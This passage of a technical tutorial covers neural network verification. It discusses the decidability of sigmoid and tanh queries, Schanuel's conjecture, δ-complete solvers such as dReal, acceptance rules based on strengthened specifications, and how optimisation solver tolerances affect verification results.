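and y = tanh(z) becomes y(e²ᶻ + 1) = e²ᶻ − 1. ReLU is a choice between two linear cases, and everything else in the network is linear. "Some input in the region has a negative margin" is now a statement about real numbers with exponentials. An algorithm for Tarski's problem would decide whether it is true.

The other direction starts from an algorithm that decides every verification query, and uses it to decide statements with exponentials. The main step is to build the natural logarithm out of activations. For x ≥ 1 this is immediate, since NLReLU(x − 1) = ln(x). For x between 0 and 1, Isac and colleagues use the identity

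ln(x) = σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x).

Expanding the right-hand side gives ln(x) − ln(1 − x) − ln(1 + x) + ln(1 − x) + ln(1 + x), where everything except ln(x) cancels. At x = 0.5, the three terms of the original right-hand side are 0, −1.099 and 0.405, which sum to −0.693, or ln(0.5). A network cannot compute the inverse of a sigmoid directly, but a query can include an unknown a with the constraint σ(a) = x.

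Logarithms can be used to express multiplication, because for positive numbers c = ab exactly when ln(c) = ln(a) + ln(b). Zero and negative numbers need only a few extra cases. Logarithms can also express exponentials, because y = exp(x) exactly when x = ln(y). Any combination of sums, products and exponentials can therefore be written as a query about activations.

One complication is that a verification query can express only whether suitable values exist, while statements in Tarski's problem can mix "for all" and "there exists". Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that every formula with exponentials is equivalent to one that uses only "there exists", but Isac and colleagues know of no general way to compute that formula. They therefore use the function e^(1/(1+x²)). Wilkie and Angus Macintyre had shown that the conversion is computable for statements with this function, and that an algorithm for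 deciding them would also yield one for the ordinary exponential. The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) present a shorter proof that needs no conversion, because the specification itself may contain both quantifiers.

The equivalence is proved only for networks that can also use NLReLU, although it is often quoted as a result about sigmoid and tanh alone. Without NLReLU, the proof shows only that a positive answer to Tarski's problem would make sigmoid and tanh verification decidable. A complete verifier for sigmoid and tanh might exist even if the answer were negative. Isac and colleagues named the removal of NLReLU as future work, and Bollig still includes it in April 2026. The construction also lets its unknowns range over all real numbers, so it does not by itself show that queries over a bounded box are equally hard. The theorem does not cover GELU, because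 GELU contains the normal distribution function, which cannot be written as a finite formula in arithmetic and exponentials.

### What Schanuel's conjecture would settle

Macintyre and Wilkie gave a conditional answer to Tarski's problem in 1996, showing that statements with exponentials are decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an open problem about the exponential function, is true.

The version they need concerns any n real numbers that are linearly independent over the rationals, meaning that no combination of them with rational coefficients is zero unless every coefficient is zero. Put these numbers together with their exponentials to get a list of 2n numbers. The conjecture is that at least n numbers on the list are algebraically independent, so that no nontrivial polynomial equation with rational coefficients connects them. For the single number 1, the list is 1 and e, and the conjecture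 reduces to the known fact that e is not a root of any such polynomial. For the pair 1 and e, it implies that no such polynomial connects e and eᵉ. (D'Aquino and Eterović (2026), in *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel*, state the general version, for complex numbers.)

Schanuel's conjecture matters to verification because it helps determine whether an expression is exactly zero. Computing digits can show that a number is not zero, but never that it is exactly zero. Roughly speaking, if the conjecture is true, an expression built from exponentials can be exactly zero only for an algebraic reason, which an algorithm can search for.

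*On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026) makes the conditional algorithm easy to describe. The paper starts from axioms for an ordered number system with a function exp that equals 1 at zero and is its own derivative. It adds that every nonempty set has a least upper bound if it is bounded above and can be defined by a formula. If Schanuel's conjecture holds for real numbers, these axioms prove or refute every statement in Tarski's problem. A program can then decide a statement by listing all possible proofs from the axioms until it reaches a proof of the statement or of its negation.

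Because the axioms are true of the real numbers, every answer this program gives is correct, even if Schanuel's conjecture is false. The conjecture is needed only to guarantee that the program stops. Combined with the translation of networks into formulas, the program gives a verifier for sigmoid and tanh networks that is sound, and also complete if the conjecture holds, but it would be far too slow to use. *Algorithmic Applications of Schanuel's Conjecture*, by Karimov, Nieuwveld and colleagues, surveys other algorithms that need the conjecture to terminate or to be correct.

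Keeping the inputs in a box does not remove the need for Schanuel's conjecture, at least by this route. Every pre-activation then stays within known limits, so the query can be expressed using only the exponential on a bounded interval. But even for that restricted exponential, Berarducci and Gallinaro need the conjecture to show that their axioms settle every statement. They also recall Macintyre and Wilkie's proof that decidability of statements with exponentials is equivalent to a weak form of the conjecture. A positive solution to Tarski's problem would therefore also prove a new theorem in number theory.

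Schanuel's conjecture was still unproved in November 2026, when D'Aquino and Eterović assumed it to answer a question about the common zeros of exponential polynomials.

### Unknown, undecidable or slow

For feed-forward networks with sigmoid and tanh activations, no algorithm is known that provably finishes with a correct answer on every verification query. Isac and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of none, and the proof-listing program does not change this, because its termination depends on a conjecture. Verification of smooth networks is often described as undecidable, but nobody has proved this for these networks.

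Showing that the problem is undecidable would require a proof that no such algorithm can exist. Such proofs exist for related problems. Isac and colleagues cite one for statements about real numbers that may use the sine function, the exponential, and the constants π and ln 2. Sine is zero at infinitely many evenly spaced points, so formulas can use it to define the whole numbers, and statements about whole numbers are undecidable. The exponential alone cannot be used to define the whole numbers. As Berarducci and Gallinaro explain, Wilkie's work implies that any set of real numbers definable with the exponential is a finite union of intervals and points, and the set of whole numbers is not such a union.

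Unlimited repetition is another source of undecidability. *Iterated Narrow Networks* proves that no algorithm can decide, for every ReLU network with four neurons per layer, whether repeatedly feeding its output back in as input will ever lead from a given starting region to a given target region. The question becomes decidable if the number of repetitions has a fixed limit. Similarly, Bollig proves that no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent network, which processes a sequence one symbol at a time, whether some sequence produces an output of at least one half. Neither proof applies to a feed-forward network, because it evaluates each layer once and stops.

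Whether a problem is decidable is separate from how long a verifier takes to solve it. Verification of ReLU networks is decidable, but large ones can still exhaust a verifier's time limit. Interval splitting never settles the zero-margin example, even though that network has only two neurons and belongs to a decidable class. A proof of Schanuel's conjecture would not make timeouts on large tanh networks rarer.

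## Answering only "unsatisfiable" or "satisfiable up to δ"

Nobody knows an algorithm that provably settles the exact question for every smooth network, but a slightly looser question has one. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, define it for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), the problem of deciding whether some values of a formula's variables make the formula true. Their formulas can contain functions such as exp and sine, and every variable has a bounded range. The user picks a positive number δ, and the solver returns one of two answers:

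- **unsat**: no values satisfy the formula.
- **δ-sat**: some values satisfy the δ-weakening of the formula, a copy in which every constraint is looser by δ.

When both answers are true, the solver may return either. A solver that always stops with a correct answer of this kind is δ-complete.

### What δ-sat means for the margin

An equation f = 0 has the δ-weakening |f| ≤ δ. For inequalities, the companion paper *δ-Decidability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) replaces g > 0 with g > −δ. A verifier looking for a violation asks whether some x in the region has m(x) < 0, which is the same as −m(x) > 0. The δ-weakening is −m(x) > −δ, or m(x) < δ. Unsat therefore proves m* ≥ 0, while δ-sat proves only m* < δ. (This assumes that the user enters the margin as a single expression in x.)

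| Result | What it proves | Does the property hold? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof | m* ≥ 0 | Yes |
| Unsat | m* ≥ 0 | Yes |
| Counterexample | m* < 0 | No |
| Undecided | −ε ≤ m* < ε | Unknown |
| δ-sat | m* < δ | Unknown |

A verifier with three verdicts can serve as a δ-complete solver if its search always stops. With ε = δ, it reports a proof as unsat and either a counterexample or an undecided verdict as δ-sat. This is correct because m* is below δ in both δ-sat cases, but the answer no longer distinguishes a counterexample from an undecided verdict. With δ = 0.001, the two-neuron tanh network gets δ-sat both for b = 0.29, where it is unsafe, and for b = 0.3003, where it is safe.

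δ-sat also gives no lower bound on m*. An undecided verdict limits any violation to ε, whereas after δ-sat the true minimum could be −0.0001 or −5.

Solvers usually return values along with δ-sat, and evaluating the network at the returned input may reveal a real counterexample. A nonnegative margin there does not prove the network safe, because the solver may have stopped before reaching a worse input. For example, with b = 0.29 and δ = 0.05, a solver can correctly answer δ-sat after finding x = −0.3, where the margin is 0.044. The network is still unsafe, because x = −0.5 is a counterexample.

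dReal, a solver that Gao and colleagues built on this theory, is the usual tool of this kind. *LLM2Cert* (2026), which uses language models to propose stability and safety certificates for control systems, treats a δ-sat result from dReal as inconclusive about the original formula.

### The proof by grid

Gao and colleagues prove that δ-complete solvers exist by describing a very simple one. It needs a modulus of continuity, a rule that gives, for any desired closeness of two outputs, a closeness of the inputs that guarantees it. If the slope of m is never steeper than K, for example, inputs within δ/(4K) of each other have margins within δ/4. For the margin query, the procedure is:

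1. Use the modulus to find a distance r such that the margins of any two inputs within r of each other differ by at most δ/4.
2. Lay a grid over the region so that every input is within r of a grid point.
3. Compute the margin at every grid point with an error below δ/8.
4. Answer δ-sat if any computed value is below δ/2, and unsat otherwise.

If some computed value is below δ/2, the true margin there is below δ/2 + δ/8 = 5δ/8. That is less than δ, so δ-sat is correct. If no computed value is below δ/2, the true margin is at least 3δ/8 at every grid point. Any other input is within r of a grid point, so its margin is at least 3δ/8 − δ/4 = δ/8. This is positive, so unsat is correct.

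The two-neuron network has slopes of at most 1 on a region of length 2. For δ = 0.001, r is 0.00025 and a grid of 4,001 points is enough. With b = 0.3003, the lowest margin is about 0.00002 and the answer is δ-sat. With b = 0.3010, the lowest margin is 0.00072, the computed values are at least 0.00059, and the answer is unsat. The interval search described earlier ended undecided on the network with b = 0.3010, which would translate to δ-sat. Both unsat and δ-sat are correct for that network, because m* lies between 0 and δ.

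A grid of the same fineness in ten dimensions would have about 10³⁶ points, so the procedure is useful only as a proof. dReal is based on branch-and-prune, which cuts away parts of a box that interval arithmetic shows cannot contain a solution, then splits what remains. For example, if the equation is x − y² = 0, with x between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 4, the left side is at most −2 when y is between 2 and 4, so the solver can cut the range of y to the interval from 0 to 2. When the solver reaches a box narrower than a set width that it cannot rule out, it stops and returns δ-sat.

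Gao and colleagues show exactly which pruning rules make this δ-complete, given a small enough width. Pruning must never enlarge a box or remove a true solution, and interval arithmetic must still allow a solution in what is left. They illustrate the need for the last condition with x² + 1 = 0 on [−1, 1]. A rule that shrank this interval to the single point x = 1 would remove no solutions, since there are none. But the solver would then answer δ-sat at a point where the left side is 2, which is wrong for any δ below 2.

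### Why the choice of answers matters

Loosening the condition does not by itself make the problem decidable. The question "is m* < δ?" still has exactly one right answer in every case. Subtracting δ from the constant in the network's output layer gives another network of the same kind, and the question becomes whether that network's minimum margin is negative. An algorithm for the looser question would therefore answer the original one too.

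In the tolerant version of their problem, Isac and colleagues ask whether a network's largest output is at least −ε instead of at least 0. Taken literally, that question is as hard as the exact one. The NP-completeness result they cite is about computing the largest output to within ε, which does leave some freedom in the answer.

The benefit of that freedom is easiest to see by computing m* approximately. Branch-and-bound, for example, can find an estimate within δ/4 of m*. The solver compares this estimate with δ/2:

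- If the estimate is at least δ/2, then m* ≥ δ/4, and unsat is correct.
- If the estimate is below δ/2, then m* < 3δ/4, and δ-sat is correct.

The estimate may be on the wrong side of δ/2, but only when m* is between δ/4 and 3δ/4, where both answers are correct. If only one answer were correct for each value of m*, there would be a sharp boundary between the two answers, and no finite accuracy would be enough to show that m* is exactly on it.

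*δ-Decidability over the Reals* uses numbers built from computer programs to show that the difficulty is real. In a simplified version, let a be 2^(−t) if a certain program halts at step t, and 0 if it never halts. Running the program for k steps gives a to within 2^(−k), so a can be approximated as closely as desired. But deciding whether a is exactly zero means deciding whether the program ever halts, and no algorithm can do that for every program. (Nobody has shown that the margins of tanh networks can encode such numbers.)

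The same paper reduces much more general formulas to a single number. It replaces "for all" with a minimum, "there exists" with a maximum, "and" with the smaller of two values, and "or" with the larger. The requirement that m(x) ≥ 0 for all x in the region becomes the minimum m*. A requirement that every state of a machine have some safe action becomes a minimum over states of a maximum over actions. In each case, the solver estimates one number and compares it with δ/2.

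*The ksmt calculus is a δ-complete decision procedure for non-linear constraints* (Brauße, Korovin and colleagues, 2021) examines how a tolerance affects whether a solver stops. The procedure, ksmt, picks values for the variables. If the values break a nonlinear constraint, it adds a linear constraint that excludes a patch around them and tries again. Its "sat" and "unsat" answers are exact, but the patches can keep shrinking, and then the search may never end. If every patch has at least some fixed radius, only finitely many rejected points fit into a bounded region. Brauße and colleagues use this to prove that a version of ksmt that may answer δ-sat always stops on bounded problems.

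A user generally cannot find out in advance whether a network lies in the overlap, where 0 ≤ m* < δ. An algorithm that could always tell would, combined with a δ-complete solver, give a complete verifier. If m* is in the overlap, the property holds. If m* is outside the overlap, the solver's answer shows whether the property holds, because unsat then means m* ≥ δ and δ-sat means m* < 0. Gao and colleagues use this argument to prove that detecting the overlap is undecidable for any class of formulas whose truth is undecidable.

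Gao and colleagues prove that, for computable functions in general, dropping either the bounded ranges or the tolerance makes the problem undecidable. They left open whether the exact problem is undecidable for formulas with only addition, multiplication and sine when the variables have bounded ranges. The well-known undecidability result for sine applies when the variables can range over all real numbers.

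### A gap between δ and 2δ

Gao and colleagues also show that the δ-version is NP-complete for formulas with functions such as exp and sine. Their result covers only formulas that nest these functions to a limited depth, because the computation needed to evaluate nested functions can grow exponentially with depth. Deep networks consist of nested functions, so they need a separate analysis. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm provide one in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, using a different form of tolerance.

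They start from a forbidden region of outputs. The answer must be "yes" if some input gives an output within δ of that region, and "no" if every output stays more than 2δ away. Between these cases, either answer will do. If the forbidden outputs are the negative numbers, the distance of a nonnegative output from the region is simply its margin, and the two problems compare as follows:

| Problem | Must report a possible violation | Either answer | Must report none |
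| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| δ-complete solving | m* < 0 | 0 ≤ m* < δ | m* ≥ δ |
| δ/2δ gap problem | m* ≤ δ | δ < m* ≤ 2δ | m* > 2δ |

A "no" in the gap problem therefore proves that m* > δ, which is stronger than what unsat proves. However, the solver has to answer "yes" for some safe networks.

The gap problem is the NP-complete robust variant mentioned earlier, and it remains NP-complete for tanh, sigmoid and GELU networks with at most six neurons per layer. One input is enough to check a "yes" answer. The checker computes the network's output on that input to within δ/4 and accepts if the result is within 3δ/2 of the forbidden region. This test separates the two cases because some input has a computed distance of at most 5δ/4 in a "yes" case, while every input has a computed distance of more than 7δ/4 in a "no" case.

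To prove hardness, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm start from ReLU networks with four neurons per layer, whose verification is already NP-hard. They replace each ReLU operation with a small smooth subnetwork that closely approximates it. This adds two neurons per layer and keeps the total output error below δ/4. The original ReLU networks keep a fixed distance between safe and unsafe cases, so the hardness doesn't come from margins extremely close to zero. They conclude that the relaxation "does not help", meaning that the problem stays NP-hard, although it does help with decidability, since a fine enough grid always gives an answer.

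### Perturbing a formula and perturbing a system

Gao and colleagues argue that it matters little for safety that δ-sat leaves the exact question open. They consider bounded model checking, which checks whether a system can reach an unsafe state within a given number of steps. An unsat answer proves that it cannot. A δ-sat answer means that the system is unsafe or that some change of at most δ to the numerical terms of the formula would make it unsafe. Since δ can be very small, they say that such a system "can hardly be regarded as safe in practice". They suggest choosing δ according to the errors the system should tolerate.

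The argument assumes that real disturbances can change the terms of the formula by as much as δ, and in the combination that causes the violation. It also assumes that a system is unacceptable if such disturbances could make it fail. Few engineers would dispute the second assumption. The first is less certain, because δ applies to the formula, and the formula may have little to do with how disturbances enter the system. *δ-Decidability over the Reals* calls these changes to the formula "syntactic perturbations".

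Multiplying the margin by 1,000 can change the solver's answer without changing the network. The conditions m(x) < 0 and 1000·m(x) < 0 describe the same violations, but with δ = 0.001, the first becomes m(x) < 0.001 and the second m(x) < 0.000001. For the two-neuron network with b = 0.3003, m* is about 0.000017, so a solver may answer δ-sat to the first query but must answer unsat to the second. Therefore, δ-sat cannot by itself be evidence of physical fragility.

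The way the user writes out the network also matters. Isac and colleagues give an example query that has separate variables and equations for each neuron. If the two-neuron network is written this way, its query is

h₁ = tanh(2x), h₂ = tanh(x), y = b + h₁ − h₂, y < 0.

The δ-weakening allows each of the three equations to be off by δ and y to be as high as δ, so δ-sat proves only that m* < 4δ. In a deeper network, later layers can amplify the errors. In the earlier example of four layers with weight totals of 10, a deviation of δ in the first layer can grow a thousandfold by the output. A solution in which thousands of neurons each deviate by δ in the most harmful direction may not correspond to any disturbance the hardware or sensors could produce. Isac and colleagues left the relationship between output tolerance and per-neuron tolerance for future work.

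Some queries involve no physical disturbance. For example, in the earlier check that tanh(x) and 2σ(2x) − 1 are always equal, a solver may answer δ-sat for every δ even though the identity is true. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that one-sided errors are not directly useful in theorem proving, where robustness is not a concern, and recommend trying a smaller δ.

If a network that fails under a δ-perturbation is not safe in practice, then every network with 0 ≤ m* < δ should be rejected. But a δ-complete solver may accept any of them by returning unsat. It therefore doesn't test for the robustness this argument relies on, and a user who wants that robustness has to write it into the specification.

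The argument gives a good reason not to accept a network after δ-sat. But δ-sat is evidence of a defect only if δ is in meaningful units and real disturbances can affect the terms of the formula.

### Rerunning dReal with a smaller δ

Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, applied dReal to a network that estimates a car's distance from a lane marker using a camera image. They trained a second network, a decoder, to produce a 16-by-16-pixel image from the car's distance and its angle to the marker, and fed that image into the estimator. The combined network has only two inputs, so they could check it over distances and angles instead of small changes to individual pixels. The estimate had to stay within 0.25 metres of the true distance. A proof covers only images that the decoder can produce,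 so its value depends on how well those images match real ones.

The margin here is 0.25 minus the absolute error, in metres. If the user enters it as one expression, δ-sat means the error exceeds 0.25 − δ metres somewhere. A δ of 0.001 is then one millimetre, which an engineer can compare with the accuracy the car needs. The perturbation argument works much better here than for a difference between two class scores.

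Serrano and colleagues divided the range of distances and angles into 400 cells and checked each one separately. They proved 218 cells correct and found counterexamples in 56, while 126 remained unknown. The run took about 208 hours, with up to five cells checked at once, although the estimator had only 64 tanh neurons in its hidden layer. In a second experiment, they added an input for gaps in the lane marking and used a different estimator. Of 242 cells, they proved 89 correct and found counterexamples in 88, while 65 remained unknown.

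For an unknown cell, they suggest running dReal again with a smaller δ, but warn that this may never produce a definite answer. They attribute this to the undecidability of real arithmetic with transcendental functions. That explanation goes further than the known results, since their networks use ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, for which nobody has proved undecidability. The definition of δ-sat already explains why the reruns need not end:

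- If m* > 0, the solver must answer unsat once δ ≤ m*, so the reruns end with a proof.
- If m* = 0, the solver may answer δ-sat every time.
- If m* < 0, the solver must answer δ-sat every time.

Repeated δ-sat answers therefore never prove a violation, however small δ becomes. The user also has to evaluate the network at the returned inputs, and each input may still have a tiny nonnegative margin. By contrast, when m* is negative, a verifier with three verdicts must find a counterexample once ε is smaller than the violation.

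α,β-CROWN is a verifier that runs CROWN's bounds and branch-and-bound on graphics processors. In their tutorial on it, Li and colleagues say that solvers such as dReal typically scale poorly because they make little use of parallel hardware. α,β-CROWN accepts scripts written for dReal, including the δ setting, while its own interface returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". It searches for counterexamples by gradient descent on the network itself, first over the whole region and later within the smaller boxes. If it reaches a search limit before it verifies the property or finds a counterexample, the result is inconclusive, as with any timeout.

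## Verifying a stricter specification to get a one-sided guarantee

Someone deciding whether to deploy a network needs a yes or a no, but counting an undecided verdict as a yes is unsafe because the minimum margin m* may be as low as −ε. The user can instead check a stricter specification, m(x) ≥ τ for some τ > 0, in place of m(x) ≥ 0. If τ is large enough, a network that narrowly misses the stricter specification still meets the original one, so the user can accept undecided verdicts. This gives a one-sided guarantee that every accepted network is safe, though the test may reject some safe networks.

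### The acceptance rule and its proof

Run the verifier with tolerance ε on m(x) − τ. Accept the network if the verdict is a proof or undecided, and reject it if the verdict is a counterexample. Then:

- Every accepted network has m* ≥ τ − ε, so if τ ≥ ε, every accepted network is safe.
- The test accepts every network with m* ≥ τ.
- The test rejects every network with m* < τ − ε.

If τ − ε ≤ m* < τ, either decision is possible.

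This holds because subtracting τ lowers every margin by the same amount, so the smallest value of m(x) − τ is m* − τ. A proof shows that m* − τ ≥ 0, and an undecided verdict shows that m* − τ ≥ −ε. Every accepted network therefore satisfies m* ≥ τ − ε, and any network with m* < τ − ε is rejected. If m* ≥ τ, no input has m(x) − τ < 0, so a sound verifier cannot return a counterexample, and both remaining verdicts lead to acceptance.

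The proof assumes that the search ends in one of the three verdicts. The user has to treat a timeout as a rejection, even though the network may have m* ≥ τ. The proof also assumes exact margins. If the deployed network's margin can differ from the verified one by up to η, then τ must be at least ε + η.

The guarantee fails if τ < ε. For example, with ε = 0.001 and τ = 0.0005, the rule can accept an unsafe network with m* = −0.0002. Subtracting τ lowers the true minimum to −0.0007. If the lowest margin the verifier has evaluated is 0.0006, the same subtraction gives an upper bound of 0.0001. If the lower bound has reached −0.0008, the gap is 0.0009, which is less than ε, so the verifier stops undecided and the rule accepts the network. For any τ < ε, an undecided verdict is compatible with negative values of m* from τ − ε up to zero, and no such values remain when τ = ε.

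The δ/2δ gap problem in *Iterated Narrow Networks* has the same form. If the margin is the distance between the network's output and the forbidden region, and τ = 2δ with ε slightly below δ, then the test accepts whenever m* > 2δ and rejects whenever m* ≤ δ, as the gap problem requires. A fast test would therefore solve the gap problem, which is NP-complete.

### The two-neuron network with τ = ε = 0.001

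For the network with margin m(x) = b + tanh(2x) − tanh(x), subtracting τ from the margin is the same as lowering b by 0.001. The interval search from earlier gives these results:

| b | m* | Verdict on m(x) ≥ 0 | Verdict on m(x) ≥ 0.001 | Strengthened test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.29 | −0.01028 | counterexample | counterexample | reject |
| 0.3003 | 0.00002 | undecided | counterexample | reject |
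| 0.3010 | 0.00072 | undecided | counterexample | reject |
| 0.3012 | 0.00092 | proof | counterexample | reject |
| 0.3013 | 0.00102 | proof | undecided | accept |
| 0.31 | 0.00972 | proof | proof | accept |

With b = 0.31, the search empties its list in the eighth round, as it did on the original specification. This run proves that m* ≥ 0.001, a stronger bound than the m* ≥ 0.000016 from the original run.

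With b = 0.29, the counterexample from the original run, x = −0.5, breaks both requirements.

With b = 0.3003, the verifier stops at the same input, x = −0.5, where the margin is now 0.00082. That is below 0.001, so the test rejects the network, even though every input in the region, including this one, meets the original requirement. Another verifier could accept this network, but only if the lowest margin it had evaluated when it stopped were between 0.001 and 0.001017.

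What a counterexample to the strengthened specification shows about safety therefore depends on its margin. If the margin is negative, the network is unsafe. If it is between 0 and τ, the counterexample shows only that m* < τ, and the network may be safe or unsafe.

The network with b = 0.3013 is accepted on an undecided verdict. Its strengthened run is the earlier run for b = 0.3003, which stopped after 11 rounds with a lower bound of −0.00073. Adding τ back gives m* ≥ 0.00027, so the network is safe.

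Strengthening the specification can make the test reject safe networks. In the row for b = 0.3012, the verifier could prove the network safe on the original specification, but the strengthened test rejects it. Any network with 0 ≤ m* < τ has an input that violates the stricter requirement. The test accepts such a network only if the search closes the gap to ε without evaluating any such input. A verifier that is better at finding low margins will therefore reject more of these safe networks.

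### When strengthening adds nothing

A user who sees all three verdicts already has a safe rule for the original specification, which is to accept proofs and reject everything else. The possible rules compare as follows:

| Specification | Verdicts that lead to acceptance | Must accept | Either | Must reject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| m(x) ≥ 0 | proof | m* ≥ ε | 0 ≤ m* < ε | m* < 0 |
| m(x) ≥ 0 | proof or undecided | m* ≥ 0 | −ε ≤ m* < 0 | m* < −ε |
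| m(x) ≥ τ | proof or undecided | m* ≥ τ | τ − ε ≤ m* < τ | m* < τ − ε |
| m(x) ≥ τ | proof | m* ≥ τ + ε | τ ≤ m* < τ + ε | m* < τ |

With τ = ε, accepting only proofs of the original specification gives the same guarantee as the strengthened test. In the band where either decision is possible, this rule is better because tighter lower bounds let it accept more safe networks. Of the six networks above, it accepts the two that the strengthened test accepts and also the one with b = 0.3012.

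Strengthening is also redundant when the tool reports its lower bound L, because L ≥ 0 already proves that the network is safe. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier for ReLU networks that returns an interval at most ε wide containing m*, unless it can stop early with a proof or a counterexample. A user who wants a margin of τ can let the search continue until the interval is at most ε wide, then check whether L ≥ τ. One run then determines whether m* ≥ τ for every τ outside the interval.

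Strengthening the specification helps when a tool gives the same verdict for a proof and for a result that holds only within its error tolerance. DeepGO, for example, returns only "safe" or "unsafe". If its stated error bound of 2ε holds, a user can check m(x) ≥ 2ε and rely on a "safe" verdict.

Verifying a stricter specification can also help when every run must end in acceptance or rejection and the developer wants a reason for each rejection. If a network is rejected because the verdict on the original specification was undecided, the developer may have no input that falls below the required margin. Unless it times out, the strengthened test rejects only when it has found an input with m(x) < τ, which the developer can inspect or add to the training data.

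### Solvers that ignore small violations

Optimisation solvers are a common example of tools that can report a constraint as satisfied when it is slightly violated. Gurobi is a commercial solver for linear programs and for mixed-integer programs, in which some variables must be whole numbers. According to Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, the solver treats a constraint as satisfied if the solution violates it by no more than a feasibility tolerance, 10⁻⁶ by default. In the manual's smallest example, a number x must satisfy x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 10⁻¹⁰. No such number exists, but x = 0 meets both constraints within the tolerance, so the solver may report the problem as feasible or as infeasible.

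Whether this tolerance is dangerous depends on which constraint the user enters. A verifier that uses such a solver typically enters the violation, m(x) ≤ 0, and checks whether any input satisfies it. Loosening that constraint can cause false alarms, which are errors on the safe side.

A designer, on the other hand, gives the solver the requirement. Suppose the solver must choose the smallest b for which the two-neuron network's output is nonnegative at each input on a list. It may return a value that is too small by 10⁻⁶ and report that every constraint holds, although the output at one input is −10⁻⁶. *Tolerances and numerical issues*, from the documentation of JuMP, a modelling language for such solvers, describes a solution like this as wrong only relative to what the user expected, since it satisfies the constraints to the given tolerances. Requiring an output of at least 10⁻⁶ at each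 input makes up for the shortfall.

This works only if 10⁻⁶ really limits the shortfall in the margin. The solver applies its tolerance to each constraint separately, so a network entered layer by layer can amplify the error, as in the full-space formulation. The Gurobi manual illustrates this with the chain

x ≥ 10y₁, y₁ = 10y₂, y₂ = 10y₃, y₃ = 10y₄, y₄ = 10y₅, y₅ = 10y,

where y must be between 0 and 10. Exact arithmetic gives x ≥ 0. But the solver may accept y = −10⁻⁶, and six multiplications by ten then allow x = −1.

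Mixed-integer models have a further weakness, because the solver also accepts values that are only nearly whole numbers. A common ReLU encoding uses a variable a that must be 0 or 1 and a constraint such as y ≤ u·a, where u is an upper bound on the output y. The constraint forces y to zero when the neuron is off (a = 0). By default, Gurobi accepts a = 0.0000099999 as zero. In the manual's example of such a constraint, u is 10⁶, which allows a value of 9.999 where the user intended zero. Reducing u to 1,000 cuts the error to about 0.01.

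The solver can also return a solution that violates a constraint by more than its tolerance. A Gurobi support page explains a log warning about a violation of 6.1 × 10⁻⁶, about six times the default tolerance. Gurobi's *Tolerances and Ill Conditioning* says that, for mixed-integer models, the company cannot mathematically prove that a returned solution is optimal.

No choice of τ protects against a solver that wrongly reports "infeasible", which a verifier would treat as proof that no violation exists. The Gurobi manual shows this kind of failure on a linear program with 975 constraints and an optimum of about −4,497. Randomly rescaling the variables by factors of up to 10⁸ changes their units but not the problem, yet the solver then stops almost at once and reports that the model is "infeasible or unbounded".

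The ε in the acceptance rule must therefore be a proven bound on the error in the margin, rather than a solver setting. The designer can check a finite list of inputs by evaluating the finished network at each one, but checking a whole region requires running a verifier on the finished network.

Shrinking the claimed input region by a guessed amount has the same problem. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, consider a user who verifies a network for an input radius of 0.1 and then claims robustness only for 0.09999. They warn that the radius an unsound verifier reports may differ from the true one by much more than this margin of 0.00001.

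### The mirrored query

Strengthening the requirement makes acceptance reliable, but a user who wants reliable rejections has to weaken it instead. Weakening it is useful with a δ-complete solver, because a δ-sat answer to the query m(x) < 0 proves only that m* < δ.

The user instead asks for an input with m(x) < −δ. Loosening this condition by δ gives m(x) < 0, so δ-sat now proves a real violation. However, unsat becomes weaker, because it shows only that no input has a margin below −δ (m* ≥ −δ).

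| Query | Unsat proves | δ-sat proves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| m(x) < 0 | m* ≥ 0 | m* < δ |
| m(x) < −δ | m* ≥ −δ | m* < 0 |

The two queries recover the three verdicts. The user first asks whether any input x satisfies m(x) < 0, and unsat proves that the network is safe. If the answer is δ-sat, the user asks the same question for m(x) < −δ, and a second δ-sat proves that the network is unsafe. If the second answer is unsat, the two results give −δ ≤ m* < δ, which is the undecided verdict with ε = δ.

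With δ = 0.001, the solver must return δ-sat for both queries on the two-neuron network with b = 0.29, because the network's minimum margin of −0.0103 is below −δ. With b = 0.3003, the solver may return δ-sat for the first query but must return unsat for the second, because no input has a negative margin.

These thresholds apply when the user enters the margin as one expression. If the user writes out the two-neuron network neuron by neuron, as in the earlier example, the mirrored query must specify a margin below −4δ.

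Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao (2018), in *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals*, use the mirrored query as part of an algorithm that looks for design values x that satisfy a condition for every value of y. The solver keeps boxes of possible designs, searches for a y that breaks the condition, and uses it to remove designs that fail. A y that only nearly breaks the condition may remove nothing. The solver then makes progress only by splitting boxes, and it may eventually return a tiny box that contains no acceptable design, even by the loosened standard.

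To prevent this, they require y to break the condition by at least some amount s, and solve that query with a tolerance δ′ smaller than s. Any y that the solver returns then breaks the condition by at least s − δ′, so it is a real counterexample. If the solver finds none, no y breaks the condition by more than s. This amount must be less than the tolerance δ of the whole problem, so δ′ < s < δ. In their experiments, they used δ′ = 0.98δ and s = 0.99δ.

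Verifiers made for neural networks can also report false counterexamples. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) built test cases with known answers. For some ReLU networks, they used a mixed-integer program to compute the largest input radius at which the classification stays the same, then set the test radius to 0.999 times that value. The labels therefore depend on the solver's accuracy. Several verifiers wrongly reported these networks as non-robust, which Troxell and colleagues attribute mainly to numerical tolerances. A verifier that required a violation larger than its proven error bound would not raise such false alarms.

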